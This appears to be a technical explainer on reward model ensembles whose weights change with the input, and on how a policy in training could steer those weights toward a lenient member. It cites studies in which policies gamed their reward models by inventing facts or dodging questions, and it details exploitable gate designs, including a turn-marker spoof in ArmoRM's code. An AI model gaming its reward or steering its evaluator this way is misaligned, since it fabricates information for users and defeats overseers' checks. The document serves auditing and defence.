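# Policy exploitation of input-dependent weights in reward model ensembles

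## Reward model ensembles and overoptimization

A reward model is trained to score responses to prompts, giving better responses higher scores. Developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since every reward model makes mistakes, some developers score each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into one.

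The simplest ensembles give every member the same weight on every input. Others compute separate weights for each input, so one member can dominate on a mathematics problem and another on a medical question. If these weights depend on the policy's output, the policy could learn to write in a way that shifts weight onto whichever member scores that output too high.

### How a policy trains against a reward model

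A much-copied version of the recipe appears in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors labeled the data. For each prompt a labeler saw between four and nine responses and ranked them, and every ranking broke down into pairs (nine responses give 36). Each pair consists of a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ to the same prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

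P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Training adjusts the reward model r to minimize the average negative logarithm of this probability over the pairs. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The labels are noisy, since labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The formula for preference probability uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes no probability, so the training data do not determine this offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that two equally accurate reward models may therefore differ by an arbitrary amount on each prompt, which makes the lowest or median of their scores meaningless. They fix this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the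 two scores in each pair toward zero, which puts the ensemble members on a common scale.

Once the reward model is ready, the policy starts as a copy of a model that has already learned from human-written demonstrations. For each response y it receives

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit exploitation of the reward model. Most of their comparison data came from models close to the starting point, so it makes sense to trust the scores more there.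 The penalty does nothing to correct the scores themselves, though. It makes all movement expensive, including movement toward better responses.

### The proxy and gold protocol

A rising reward model score during training may mean that the policy's responses are improving, or that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. Telling these apart requires a second, more trusted measure, but human judgments are expensive to collect at every step of a run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with a synthetic setup that later work has reused many times. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy model's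 score, called the proxy reward, and used the gold model's score on the same responses, called the gold reward, only as a more trusted check.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward climbed at first and then fell. Overoptimization is the name for that second stretch, where further optimization raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two curves:

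Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly they erode (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient). The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, with all the improvement lost, at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they could take more optimization before the gold reward began to fall. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when checked out to n = 60,000.

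Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy does not explain the decline. In the simple cases they worked out, where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise but still raises the gold reward.

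In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

These results all came from GPT-3-era models and a gold standard that was itself a reward model, so the curves are best treated as historical. The basic pattern has held up in some newer settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run in which the reward came from rubrics (lists of grading criteria) instead of a conventional reward model. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score continued rising to 72%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the protocol with a 70-billion-parameter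 gold model. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Past a certain point, letting the policy move further adds nothing unless the proxy also gets much more data. Their experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

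Gold reward does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It gets every score wrong but still ranks all responses correctly, so picking the top-scoring response does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the behavior that optimization finds. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small policies with a KL penalty, and the gold reward mostly leveled off. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. An auditor who looks only for a falling gold reward would miss most of this.

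### Averages and worst cases

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k members with scores r₁ to r_k. The uniform mean is the plain average:

R_mean(x, y) = (1/k) · Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

The worst-case score is the lowest score that any member gives:

R_min(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

The last rule subtracts a multiple of the variance between members from the mean, with a coefficient λ that the designer picks:

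R_var(x, y) = R_mean(x, y) − λ · (1/k) · Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − R_mean(x, y))²

Each rule amounts to a bet about how the members go wrong. The uniform mean relies on errors that mostly cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the condition exact for members whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ with one another. The variance of the mean's error is then

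σ² · (1/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ)

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to one fifth of a single member's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths, and adding more members cannot bring it below one half. Averaging also does not stop a policy from exploiting one bad member. It divides that member's error by k, the number of members, but the policy can still gain reward by exploiting the error if it is large enough.

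The worst-case score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it, and that member can differ between responses. However, if one member scores a good response too low, the combined score will be too low as well. The worst-case score also depends on the common scale described above, since a member with a low offset would otherwise set the score on every response. Subtracting the variance treats disagreement as a warning, which assumes that members disagree when one of them is wrong.

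If a response deserves a score of 1 and three members give it 1, 1 and 4, the uniform mean is 2 and the worst-case score is 1. The variance is 2, so with λ = 0.5 the last rule also gives 1. If all three members instead make the same mistake and give it 4, the variance is 0 and every rule returns 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing the members' scores with each other cannot reveal an error that all of them share; detecting it requires an outside measure of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues show one such error, a long-winded reply that fails to answer the user but that every member of their ensemble scored well.

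### Weights that change with the input

The fourth rule lets the weights vary:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x, y) · rᵢ(x, y), with every wᵢ(x, y) ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ(x, y) = 1

The gate is the function that sets the ensemble's weights. A gate that puts all the weight on one member is called a router. Weights are prompt-only if the gate computes them from the prompt alone, and response-dependent if they depend at all on the response.

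Designers want gates because reward models are good at different things. Wu and Lu (2025) note in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that the top model overall on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, beat the runner-up on mathematics and safety but lost to it on factuality. Averaging the two would dilute each model's strengths with the other's weaknesses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that any fixed weights have the same problem, because a safety score should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student wants help with algebra. Routing also takes less compute, because only one member has to run on each input.

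Choosing a reward model for each query improves accuracy modestly. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach reached 90.44% accuracy on RewardBench 2, against 87.19% for the best single model and 87.44% for an ensemble that merged the models' outputs. But a benchmark is a fixed set of texts that nobody wrote to influence the router, whereas a policy in training writes new text at every step and is rewarded for whatever scores well.

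Fu and Xue (2025) argue in *UMM-RM* that when a reward model's router keeps choosing the same expert, or specialized sub-network, for one region of inputs, the policy may exploit that expert's mistakes. They offer this as a reason for merging the experts after training, not as a measured result.

Two graders are enough to see the problem. Suppose that a strict member gives low scores to factual claims without support, and that a lenient member, trained on fiction, gives high scores to vivid and specific prose whether or not it is true. The gate reads the response. It gives the strict member most of the weight when the text looks like a factual answer and the lenient member most of the weight when the text looks like a story. A user asks when a small town got its first railway station, and the policy does not have the answer. With made-up numbers, three possible responses might score like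 this:

| Response | Strict member | Lenient member | Weight on strict member | Gated score | Uniform mean | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it does not know | 6 | 4 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4 |
| States an invented date plainly | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Tells the invented date as an anecdote | 2 | 7 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2 |

The uniform mean and the worst-case score both rank the honest answer first. The gated score ranks it above the plain invention but below the invention told as an anecdote. Neither member scores the anecdote higher than the plain invention. Its gated score is 3.5 points higher only because the gate moved weight to the lenient member. Changing a response to cause such a shift is called steering. The policy doesn't need to know about the gate to do this, since reinforcement learning makes a response more likely whenever it outscores the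 alternatives.

Policies adapt to the particular flaws of the reward model that scores them. Wang, Du and colleagues trained each policy against one of two reward models, which were about equally accurate and could not verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and laws in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. These results don't show whether a policy trained against a gated ensemble of both would also learn to influence how much weight each one gets.

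## Check whether the policy can influence the weights

A policy can influence the weights only if the gate that sets them reads something the policy writes. An audit should therefore check the gate's inputs before measuring that influence. Weights can be prompt-only, response-dependent, or per-pair. With per-pair weights, the gate reads a prompt and two competing responses, then applies the same weights to both responses.

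Training depends on how responses to the same prompt compare with each other. With prompt-only weights, the difference between two responses is

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂))

Under wᵢ(x), both responses have the same weights, so one can beat the other only through higher member scores. It may get those scores by fooling a member, but that is ordinary overoptimization, a risk with any reward model. Per-pair weights give the same formula, with wᵢ(x, y₁, y₂) in place of wᵢ(x). With response-dependent weights, each response has its own weights, which is how the invented railway anecdote scored higher than the honest answer.

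You can test whether a gate is prompt-only by scoring a few hundred very different responses to one prompt and comparing the weights. A prompt-only gate returns the same weights every time, up to rounding error. The test is worth running even when the gate is documented as prompt-only, because a small implementation choice can make that description false.

### Prompt-only weights: ArmoRM

Wang and colleagues built the reward model ArmoRM in 2024, based on their argument against fixed weights. It is still in use. It was one of two production models that Nadaf (2026) tested in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models.

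The whole ensemble sits inside one network. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its hidden state (the network's internal numbers) at the last token into 19 scores for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. These objectives play the part of members. Most of the scores rise with length, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

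r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

They choose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final reward is

R(x, y) = g(f(x))ᵀ r′(x, y)

Here f(x) is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The gate g is a small network with three hidden layers, ending in a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one.

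Wang and colleagues first trained the linear layer to predict ratings from eight datasets. They then froze everything except the gate, which they trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of preference pairs. Both responses in a pair get the same weights, so the gate could lower the loss only by favoring objectives whose score differences predicted the preferred response for that kind of prompt.

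Wang and colleagues compared the gate with 19 fixed weights learned in the same setup. The gate raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 84.9% to 89.0%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.8%, and reasoning, where it rose from 92.5% to 97.3%. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%.

A single response can change these weights only if the code misidentifies the end of the prompt. Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on what follows. ArmoRM's public code, in the *modeling custom* file on Hugging Face, finds the end of the prompt by searching the entire sequence, including the response, for the last occurrence of the five-token sequence that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. This is normally the boundary between prompt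 and response. But if the response contains the same five-token sequence, the code picks a position inside the response, and the gate then uses a hidden state that depends on what the policy wrote.

Whether a policy can produce the run depends on the pipeline. The run begins with the end-of-turn marker, so a policy can't complete it if the sampler stops at that marker. But some pipelines convert the response to text and tokenize it again, which may turn markers spelled out in ordinary characters into real ones. The Hugging Face code for QRM, a later reward model, has the same search function. Recording the prompt's length before appending the response avoids the problem.

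Multi-turn conversations give the policy more ways to influence the weights. Wang and colleagues count earlier turns as part of the prompt, and in a long conversation the policy wrote about half of those turns. Suppose that the gate from the railway example takes only the conversation before the current reply as input. A user asks about the history of a town, and the policy replies in the style of a storyteller, which lowers its reward on that turn by 1 point. The user then asks when the station opened, and the policy invents a date. With the scores and weights from that example, the invented date would receive a reward of 2.5 after a factual first reply, but it receives 6.0 after the story. The policy therefore gains 3.5 points on the second turn after losing 1 on the first.

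A policy can learn this trick through reinforcement learning only if the first reply gets credit for the second reward, for example because training uses the total reward of the conversation. A pipeline gives no such credit if it takes all earlier turns from a fixed dataset and scores only the last reply, or if it trains each reply on its own score alone. If a pipeline regenerates the earlier turns with newer versions of the policy, the weights can drift from round to round even though no reply is rewarded for moving them. The same questions apply to an agent whose context includes its own notes, and to a policy that writes its own training prompts. These conclusions follow from the design. Wang and colleagues could not have observed these effects, because they tested the gate on fixed pairs of responses.

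Input-dependent weights also make a reward model harder to inspect. Many inspection tools rely on a single direction in the model's hidden state along which the reward increases. ArmoRM has no such direction, because the weights on its 19 objectives differ between prompts. Nadaf's library uses the mean of the 19 directions by default and offers the separate directions as an option. The mean suits aggregate analysis, but it leaves out the gate, so an auditor checking whether the policy steers the weights needs the separate directions and the logged weights.

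### One reward model per batch: LASeR

A router can also pick one member for many prompts at once. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) does this in a pipeline based on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO needs no numerical reward during training. A reward model marks the better response in each pair, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other.

Nguyen and colleagues use four reward models with 7 billion parameters each and batches of 16 prompts. The router receives a vector c, the average of the 16 prompts' embeddings, which come from the hidden states of the policy itself. It then picks the member k with the highest value of

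c · θₖ + α · √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

The first term predicts the payoff from using member k on prompts like these. The second is a bonus for members that the router has seldom chosen on such prompts, and α sets its size. This is LinUCB, a standard algorithm for making repeated choices when only the chosen option's payoff is observed. The policy then generates 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen member ranks them, and training uses ten pairs per prompt. After training, the router receives the negative of the training loss on that batch as its payoff.

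Since the router picks a member before the policy writes anything, and all responses in the batch face that member, no response can change who judges it. The policy's influence runs through the payoff. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

L = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−m) ), where m = β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

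and π_ref is the policy from the previous iteration. The margin m measures how far the policy has already moved toward the preferred response since then, with β as a scaling factor.

Suppose the policy has moved toward response A over response B, so that the margin m is 1 if A is labeled as preferred. A member that prefers A produces a loss of 0.31. A member that prefers B reverses the sign of m and produces a loss of 1.31. The difference between the two losses always equals the size of the margin and does not depend on which response is better. The router receives the loss only after the policy has trained on the batch, but one small update may not eliminate this difference.

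For reasoning tasks the effect is more direct, because Nguyen and colleagues add a second loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token of the preferred response. If this is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, a member that prefers A adds half as much to this loss as one that prefers B.

This can create a feedback loop. Training on a member's labels moves the policy toward responses that member scores highly. The member's labels then become easier to fit, which raises its payoff, and the router selects it more often. A member with a crude but consistent preference, such as one for long answers, would get a high payoff.

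Nguyen and colleagues instead take a low loss as a sign that the member ranks responses informatively and consistently. They add that the policy starts from a fine-tuned model that can already tell good responses from bad ones to some extent. Their measurements on RewardBench support this only modestly, because the starting model's log-probabilities for better and worse responses were mostly close together and tended to be only slightly higher for the better ones. Agreement with the policy is therefore weak evidence of a member's quality at the start of training, and weaker still once the policy begins to exploit a member.

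On a set of real user prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that the router adapted to the task. It used one member for about half of the mathematics prompts and used two others more often for creative writing, where that member was weak. Wu and Lu, however, found that LinUCB often settled on a single member after a few batches in their pipeline. They suspect that it had too few observations of each member and that the inputs were too similar. The loop described above would also make a router settle on one member, so an auditor who sees this should compare that member's labels with those of a trusted judge.

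The reported gains also vary. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, LASeR averaged 76.3% accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.9% for training with the single member that ranked highest on RewardBench and 73.7% for averaging all four members' scores. Averaging is a weak baseline here because the raw scores of different reward models may not share a scale. Choosing pairs on which the members' rankings agreed avoids that problem and reached 75.4%. When Wu and Lu ran LASeR with a different set of members, it did worse than a simple majority vote on all five of their benchmarks.

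### One reward model per pair: BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu's own design, BayesianRouter, also produces labels for DPO, but it picks an ensemble member for each pair and takes the responses into account. They argue that a reward model's reliability depends on what the two responses contain and how they differ. A language model with 135 million parameters encodes the prompt with each response, and the router takes the sum and absolute difference of the two resulting vectors as input. Swapping the responses changes neither quantity, so their order cannot affect the router's choice.

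The router learns in two stages. Wu and Lu first ran four candidate members on 50,402 pairs with known human preferences and trained the router to predict which member would be right. During policy training, the router keeps a probability distribution for each member's usefulness, draws a random value from each distribution and picks the member with the highest value. It then updates that member's distribution using the negative DPO loss. LASeR uses the same signal, and in both methods it favors members that the policy already agrees with. The first stage slows the shift toward those members because Wu and Lu made the starting distributions narrow, so new observations change them only gradually.

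A response can influence which member judges it, but its rival gets the same judge. Suppose that the strict member gives a good answer 5 and a poor one 3, and that the lenient member scores everything 4 points higher, so 9 and 7. Under a response-dependent gate, the poor answer could attract the lenient member while the good answer stays with the strict one, and the poor answer would win by 7 to 5. With BayesianRouter the result is either 5 to 3 or 9 to 7, and the good answer wins both times. In general, if the lenient member adds a constant c to both scores, then

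(r(x, y₁) + c) − (r(x, y₂) + c) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so the extra generosity cancels and steering toward it earns nothing within the pair. DPO also uses only the label, which means that a larger winning margin brings no larger reward.

The cancellation fails when a member is lenient toward only one of the two responses. In the railway example, the strict member scores the honest answer higher and the lenient member scores the anecdote higher. If the anecdote makes the pair look like fiction, the router may select the lenient member, and the anecdote wins. An auditor of a per-pair router should therefore check how often choosing a different member would reverse the label, not how much the members' average scores differ.

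This protection comes from comparing responses in pairs. Wu and Lu suggest that their router could in principle also serve reinforcement learning methods that use numerical scores, though they did not test this. If such a pipeline sent each response to the router separately, the weights would depend on the response and the protection would be lost.

Wu and Lu measured the router's accuracy only on pairs where at least one of the four members was right, so a perfect router would score 100%. On 1,723 pairs from the same source as part of its training data, the router's accuracy was 90.31%, compared with 83.17% for a majority vote and 81.43% for the best single member. On 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which it had not trained on, the router scored 87.92% and the best single member 87.65%, a difference of about eight pairs. There, the router beat every member in factuality, but at least one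 member beat it in each of mathematics, safety, precise instruction following and keeping to the topic.

Although this advantage in labeling was small, the policies trained with BayesianRouter did best on every benchmark. The first three rows below give win rates (%) against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, and the last two give accuracy (%).

| Benchmark | BayesianRouter | Best single member | Majority vote | LASeR |
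|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 63.23 | 61.86 | 60.75 | 60.50 |
| MT-Bench | 58.75 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 51.25 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 66.20 | 64.80 | 63.40 | 62.40 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.66 | 74.53 | 74.22 | 74.00 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.39 | 57.03 | 56.71 | 56.35 |

Some of these margins are small. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, so the lead over the best single member there is two conversations. The runs were also short. They made one pass over the training prompts and limited responses to 256 tokens, which left the policy little time to learn how the router behaves.

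One of Wu and Lu's side experiments bears on the worry about rewarding agreement with the policy. They replayed the 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2 through DPO training and counted correct labels. With the normal payoff and no first stage, the router labeled 85.68% of the pairs correctly. They then gave a member credit only if its loss was no higher than the average across all members. This rewards agreement with the policy more directly, but accuracy rose to 87.72%. On these pairs, labels that were easier for the policy to fit were right more often. However, the best single member scored 87.65%, so the router may simply have learned to use that member. The pairs also came from a benchmark, not from a policy that had been training against the router.

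Adaptive weights can also be used before reinforcement learning begins. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) pick 5 of 100 safety rules for each pair of responses, favoring relevant rules on which the two responses differ most. A large language model rates both responses on these five rules, the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred, and the labels are used to train one ordinary reward model called RAMO. It scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 93.9% when all 100 rules were used and 93.3% with five random rules. The rule selector is applied only to responses written by other models, so the policy that later trains against RAMO can exploit RAMO's mistakes but cannot influence the weights.

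That would change if developers used the selector live. Suppose a rater overrates a response by 0.8 on one rule. Averaged over all 100 rules, the error adds 0.008 to the response's score. But an error this large also makes the two responses differ on that rule, so the selector is likely to pick the rule, and in an average of five rules the error adds 0.16. Relabeling data with responses from the newest policy would also let the policy influence the weights this way, but more slowly, once per round.

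### Response-dependent weights: Llama 2-Chat and later designs

Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat models in 2023 with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. Each was more accurate than the other on its own kind of data, and a simple rule decided which one counted:

- If the prompt carries a safety tag, or if the response's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

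For tagged prompts this is a prompt-only router that always picks the safety model. For all other prompts, the choice depends on the response's own safety score. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta converted the result to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then standardized it. The following made-up scores, for an untagged prompt, show what happens around the threshold:

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined reward | Log-odds |
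|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| Helpful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Unhelpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| Unhelpful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.89 |

For a helpful response, a 0.02 increase in the safety score yields a gain of 4.0 in log-odds. The worst-case score would also rise from 0.14 to 0.16, but that is a gain of only 0.16 in log-odds. The larger gain is partly intended, since it strongly rewards the policy for making a risky answer safer. But the policy gets the same reward if it exploits an error in the safety model to raise the score by 0.02 without making the answer safer. An unhelpful response scores higher if it looks slightly less safe, so the policy is rewarded for the opposite of what was intended.

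The threshold missed many unsafe responses even before any policy trained against it. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe (precision 0.89), but 45% of all unsafe responses scored above it (recall 0.55). If the prompt was untagged, an unsafe response scoring above the threshold would get its full helpfulness score. Meta also tracked a more general reward model during development, saw no sign of it diverging from the combined reward, and thought that regular updates to the reward models might be the reason. That comparison covers the reward as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the switch from errors in the safety and helpfulness scores.

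*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also reports problems with hard thresholds. It examines a bonus for short answers that applies only when the main reward is high enough. If the main reward is simply right or wrong, this is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a length factor. With a reward model's continuous score, the designer has to choose a cutoff. Every cutoff in the comparison did worse than multiplication and led to overly short responses, which the paper attributes to unstable optimization caused by the hard switch.

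A gate can depend on the response and still be hard to exploit, if the only way to open it is to do the task well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for question answering that starts from F1, a measure of overlap with a known correct answer. Auxiliary terms reward evidence and charge for cost and repetition:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · auxiliary terms, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The factor that multiplies the auxiliary terms is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.311 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.731 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore gets neither bonuses nor penalties. Avoiding moderate penalties this way does not raise the total reward, because with the auxiliary terms held fixed, a higher F1 increases the total unless those terms add up to less than about −1.08.

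*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same idea to several rewards and explains why a small fixed weight on a doubtful reward may not be enough. The argument concerns GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. For example, eight responses to a hard prompt might all fail the task, while one collects an auxiliary reward with weight w and the others get nothing. The group's mean is then w/8 and its standard deviation is w · √7/8, so the standardized reward of that one response is √7, or about 2.65. The weight cancels, which means a weight of 0.001 gives the same push as a weight of 1. The proposed gate gives auxiliary rewards only if the response also satisfies a trusted reward, called the anchor. This depends on at least one of the rewards having no easy shortcut, because a policy that can fool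 the anchor can then exploit the auxiliary rewards too.

*EmoReward* (2026), a method for training models that generate emotional videos, uses a gate that multiplies each evaluator's base weight by several factors that depend on the prompt, the generated video and the training step. One factor controls evidence from faces, and another lowers evaluators' weights when they disagree about the video's meaning. Fixed formulas set these factors, and a table from an earlier run supplies further adjustments, so the gate does not learn during training. The policy can still influence the weights because the video is one of the inputs. For example, a video that one evaluator overrates and another marks down could trigger the disagreement factor and so reduce the weight of the low score. Response-dependent weights can also occur inside a single reward model if it contains a router that sends each token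 to different experts. Fu and Xue's finished model has no such router because they merge the experts after training.

The table sorts these designs by how the policy could reach the weights.

| Design | What the gate reads | Who can move the weights | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, single prompt | The prompt's last hidden state | Whoever writes the prompt | Fixed for a given prompt |
| ArmoRM, conversation | All turns before the response | The policy, through its earlier replies | From one turn to the next |
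| LASeR | Average prompt embedding and past training losses | The policy, through the labels it fits most easily | Over many batches |
| BayesianRouter | The prompt, both responses and past training losses | Either response, but for both at once; the policy, through its losses | At once within a pair; over many batches through the losses |
| RAMO | The prompt and both responses, during labeling only | The models that wrote the labeled responses | Only when developers relabel |
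| Llama 2-Chat | The prompt's safety tag and the response's safety score | The response, if the prompt has no tag | At once |
| *What Broke & Why* | The response's overlap with a known answer | The response, by being more correct | At once |
| *Multi-Reward Hacking* | The response's score on the anchor | The response, by satisfying or fooling the anchor | At once |
| *EmoReward* | The prompt, the video and the training step | The generated video and the training schedule | At once for the video; gradually for the schedule |

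## Calculate how much reward steering can earn

When a gate takes the response as input, a rewrite can change the reward by changing the members' scores, their weights, or both. Only the change in weights counts as steering, so an auditor needs to measure it separately.

### Separate the weights from the scores

Take two responses to the same prompt, y and y′. Let rᵢ and wᵢ be the members' scores and weights for y, and r′ᵢ and w′ᵢ those for y′. The combined rewards are R and R′. Then

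R′ − R = Σᵢ wᵢ · (r′ᵢ − rᵢ) + Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) · r′ᵢ

The proof uses the reward y′ would earn if the gate kept the weights it gave to y, which is Σᵢ wᵢ · r′ᵢ. The first sum, called the score term, is this amount minus R. The second, called the steering term, is R′ minus this amount. Adding them gives R′ − R.

For example, suppose a strict member scores responses A and B correctly, while a lenient member overrates B. The gate takes the response as input and gives the lenient member a high weight on B.

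| Response | Strict member | Lenient member | Weights (strict / lenient) | Gated score | Uniform mean | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The gate prefers B, while the uniform mean and the worst-case score prefer A. Going from A to B, the two terms are

- score term: 0.8 · (0.2 − 0.6) + 0.2 · (0.9 − 0.7) = −0.28
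- steering term: (0.1 − 0.8) · 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.2) · 0.9 = 0.49

They add up to the gate's preference for B, 0.21. With A's weights, B would have earned only 0.34.

Evolutionary biologists use the same algebra, known as the Price equation. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* describes how it splits a change in a population's average into changes in each class's frequency and changes in each class's value. Here the ensemble members correspond to the classes, and their weights to the frequencies. *Price's equation made clear* notes that this split is an identity and predicts nothing. It can explain why B outscored A, but it can't predict whether a policy will learn to write B.

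The split can also use the new weights in the score term and the old scores in the steering term. That gives 0.14 for the score term and 0.07 for the steering term, which makes steering seem much less important. Both splits are correct, but they measure different things. The one used here compares B's reward with what B would have earned under A's weights, which is the relevant comparison for steering. An auditor should choose one split and one reference response before looking at the results.

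### When the steering term is zero or negative

If every member gives y′ the same score c, the steering term is c · Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ). Both sets of weights add up to one, so the term is zero. Steering therefore requires the members to disagree about the new response, regardless of how much they disagreed about the old one.

Disagreement among the members also limits the steering term. If a total weight m moves from some members to others, the term is at most m times the gap between the highest and lowest scores for y′. With two members, its size equals that product. In the example, m and the gap are both 0.7, which gives 0.49.

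The steering term is zero for the uniform mean, and for any other fixed weights, because the weights never change. It is also zero for weights that depend only on the prompt when the two responses answer the same prompt.

The worst-case score does change its weights. It puts all the weight on whichever member gives the lowest score, and these weights make the total as small as possible. For the new response, then,

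Σᵢ w′ᵢ · r′ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · r′ᵢ

Subtracting the right side from the left gives the steering term, which cannot be positive. Suppose a rewrite of A raises the strict member's score from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the lenient member's from 0.7 to 0.5. The score term is 0.3, because the strict member had all the weight. The steering term is −0.4, because all the weight moves to the lenient member, which now gives the lower score. Together, the two terms lower the worst-case score from 0.6 to 0.5.

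The variance-penalized score from Coste and colleagues also fits this framework. It equals a weighted sum with

wᵢ = (1/k) · (1 − λ · (rᵢ − R_mean))

so members that score a response above the average get less weight. (If λ is large, some of these weights can be negative.) Its steering term can be positive when a rewrite makes the members agree more, since that removes part of the penalty. The score still can't exceed the uniform mean, so a policy can't use these weights to earn a lenient member's full score.

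### How a softmax gate responds to small edits

Many gates compute a number gᵢ, called a logit, for each member and turn the logits into weights with a softmax:

wᵢ = e^gᵢ / Σⱼ e^gⱼ

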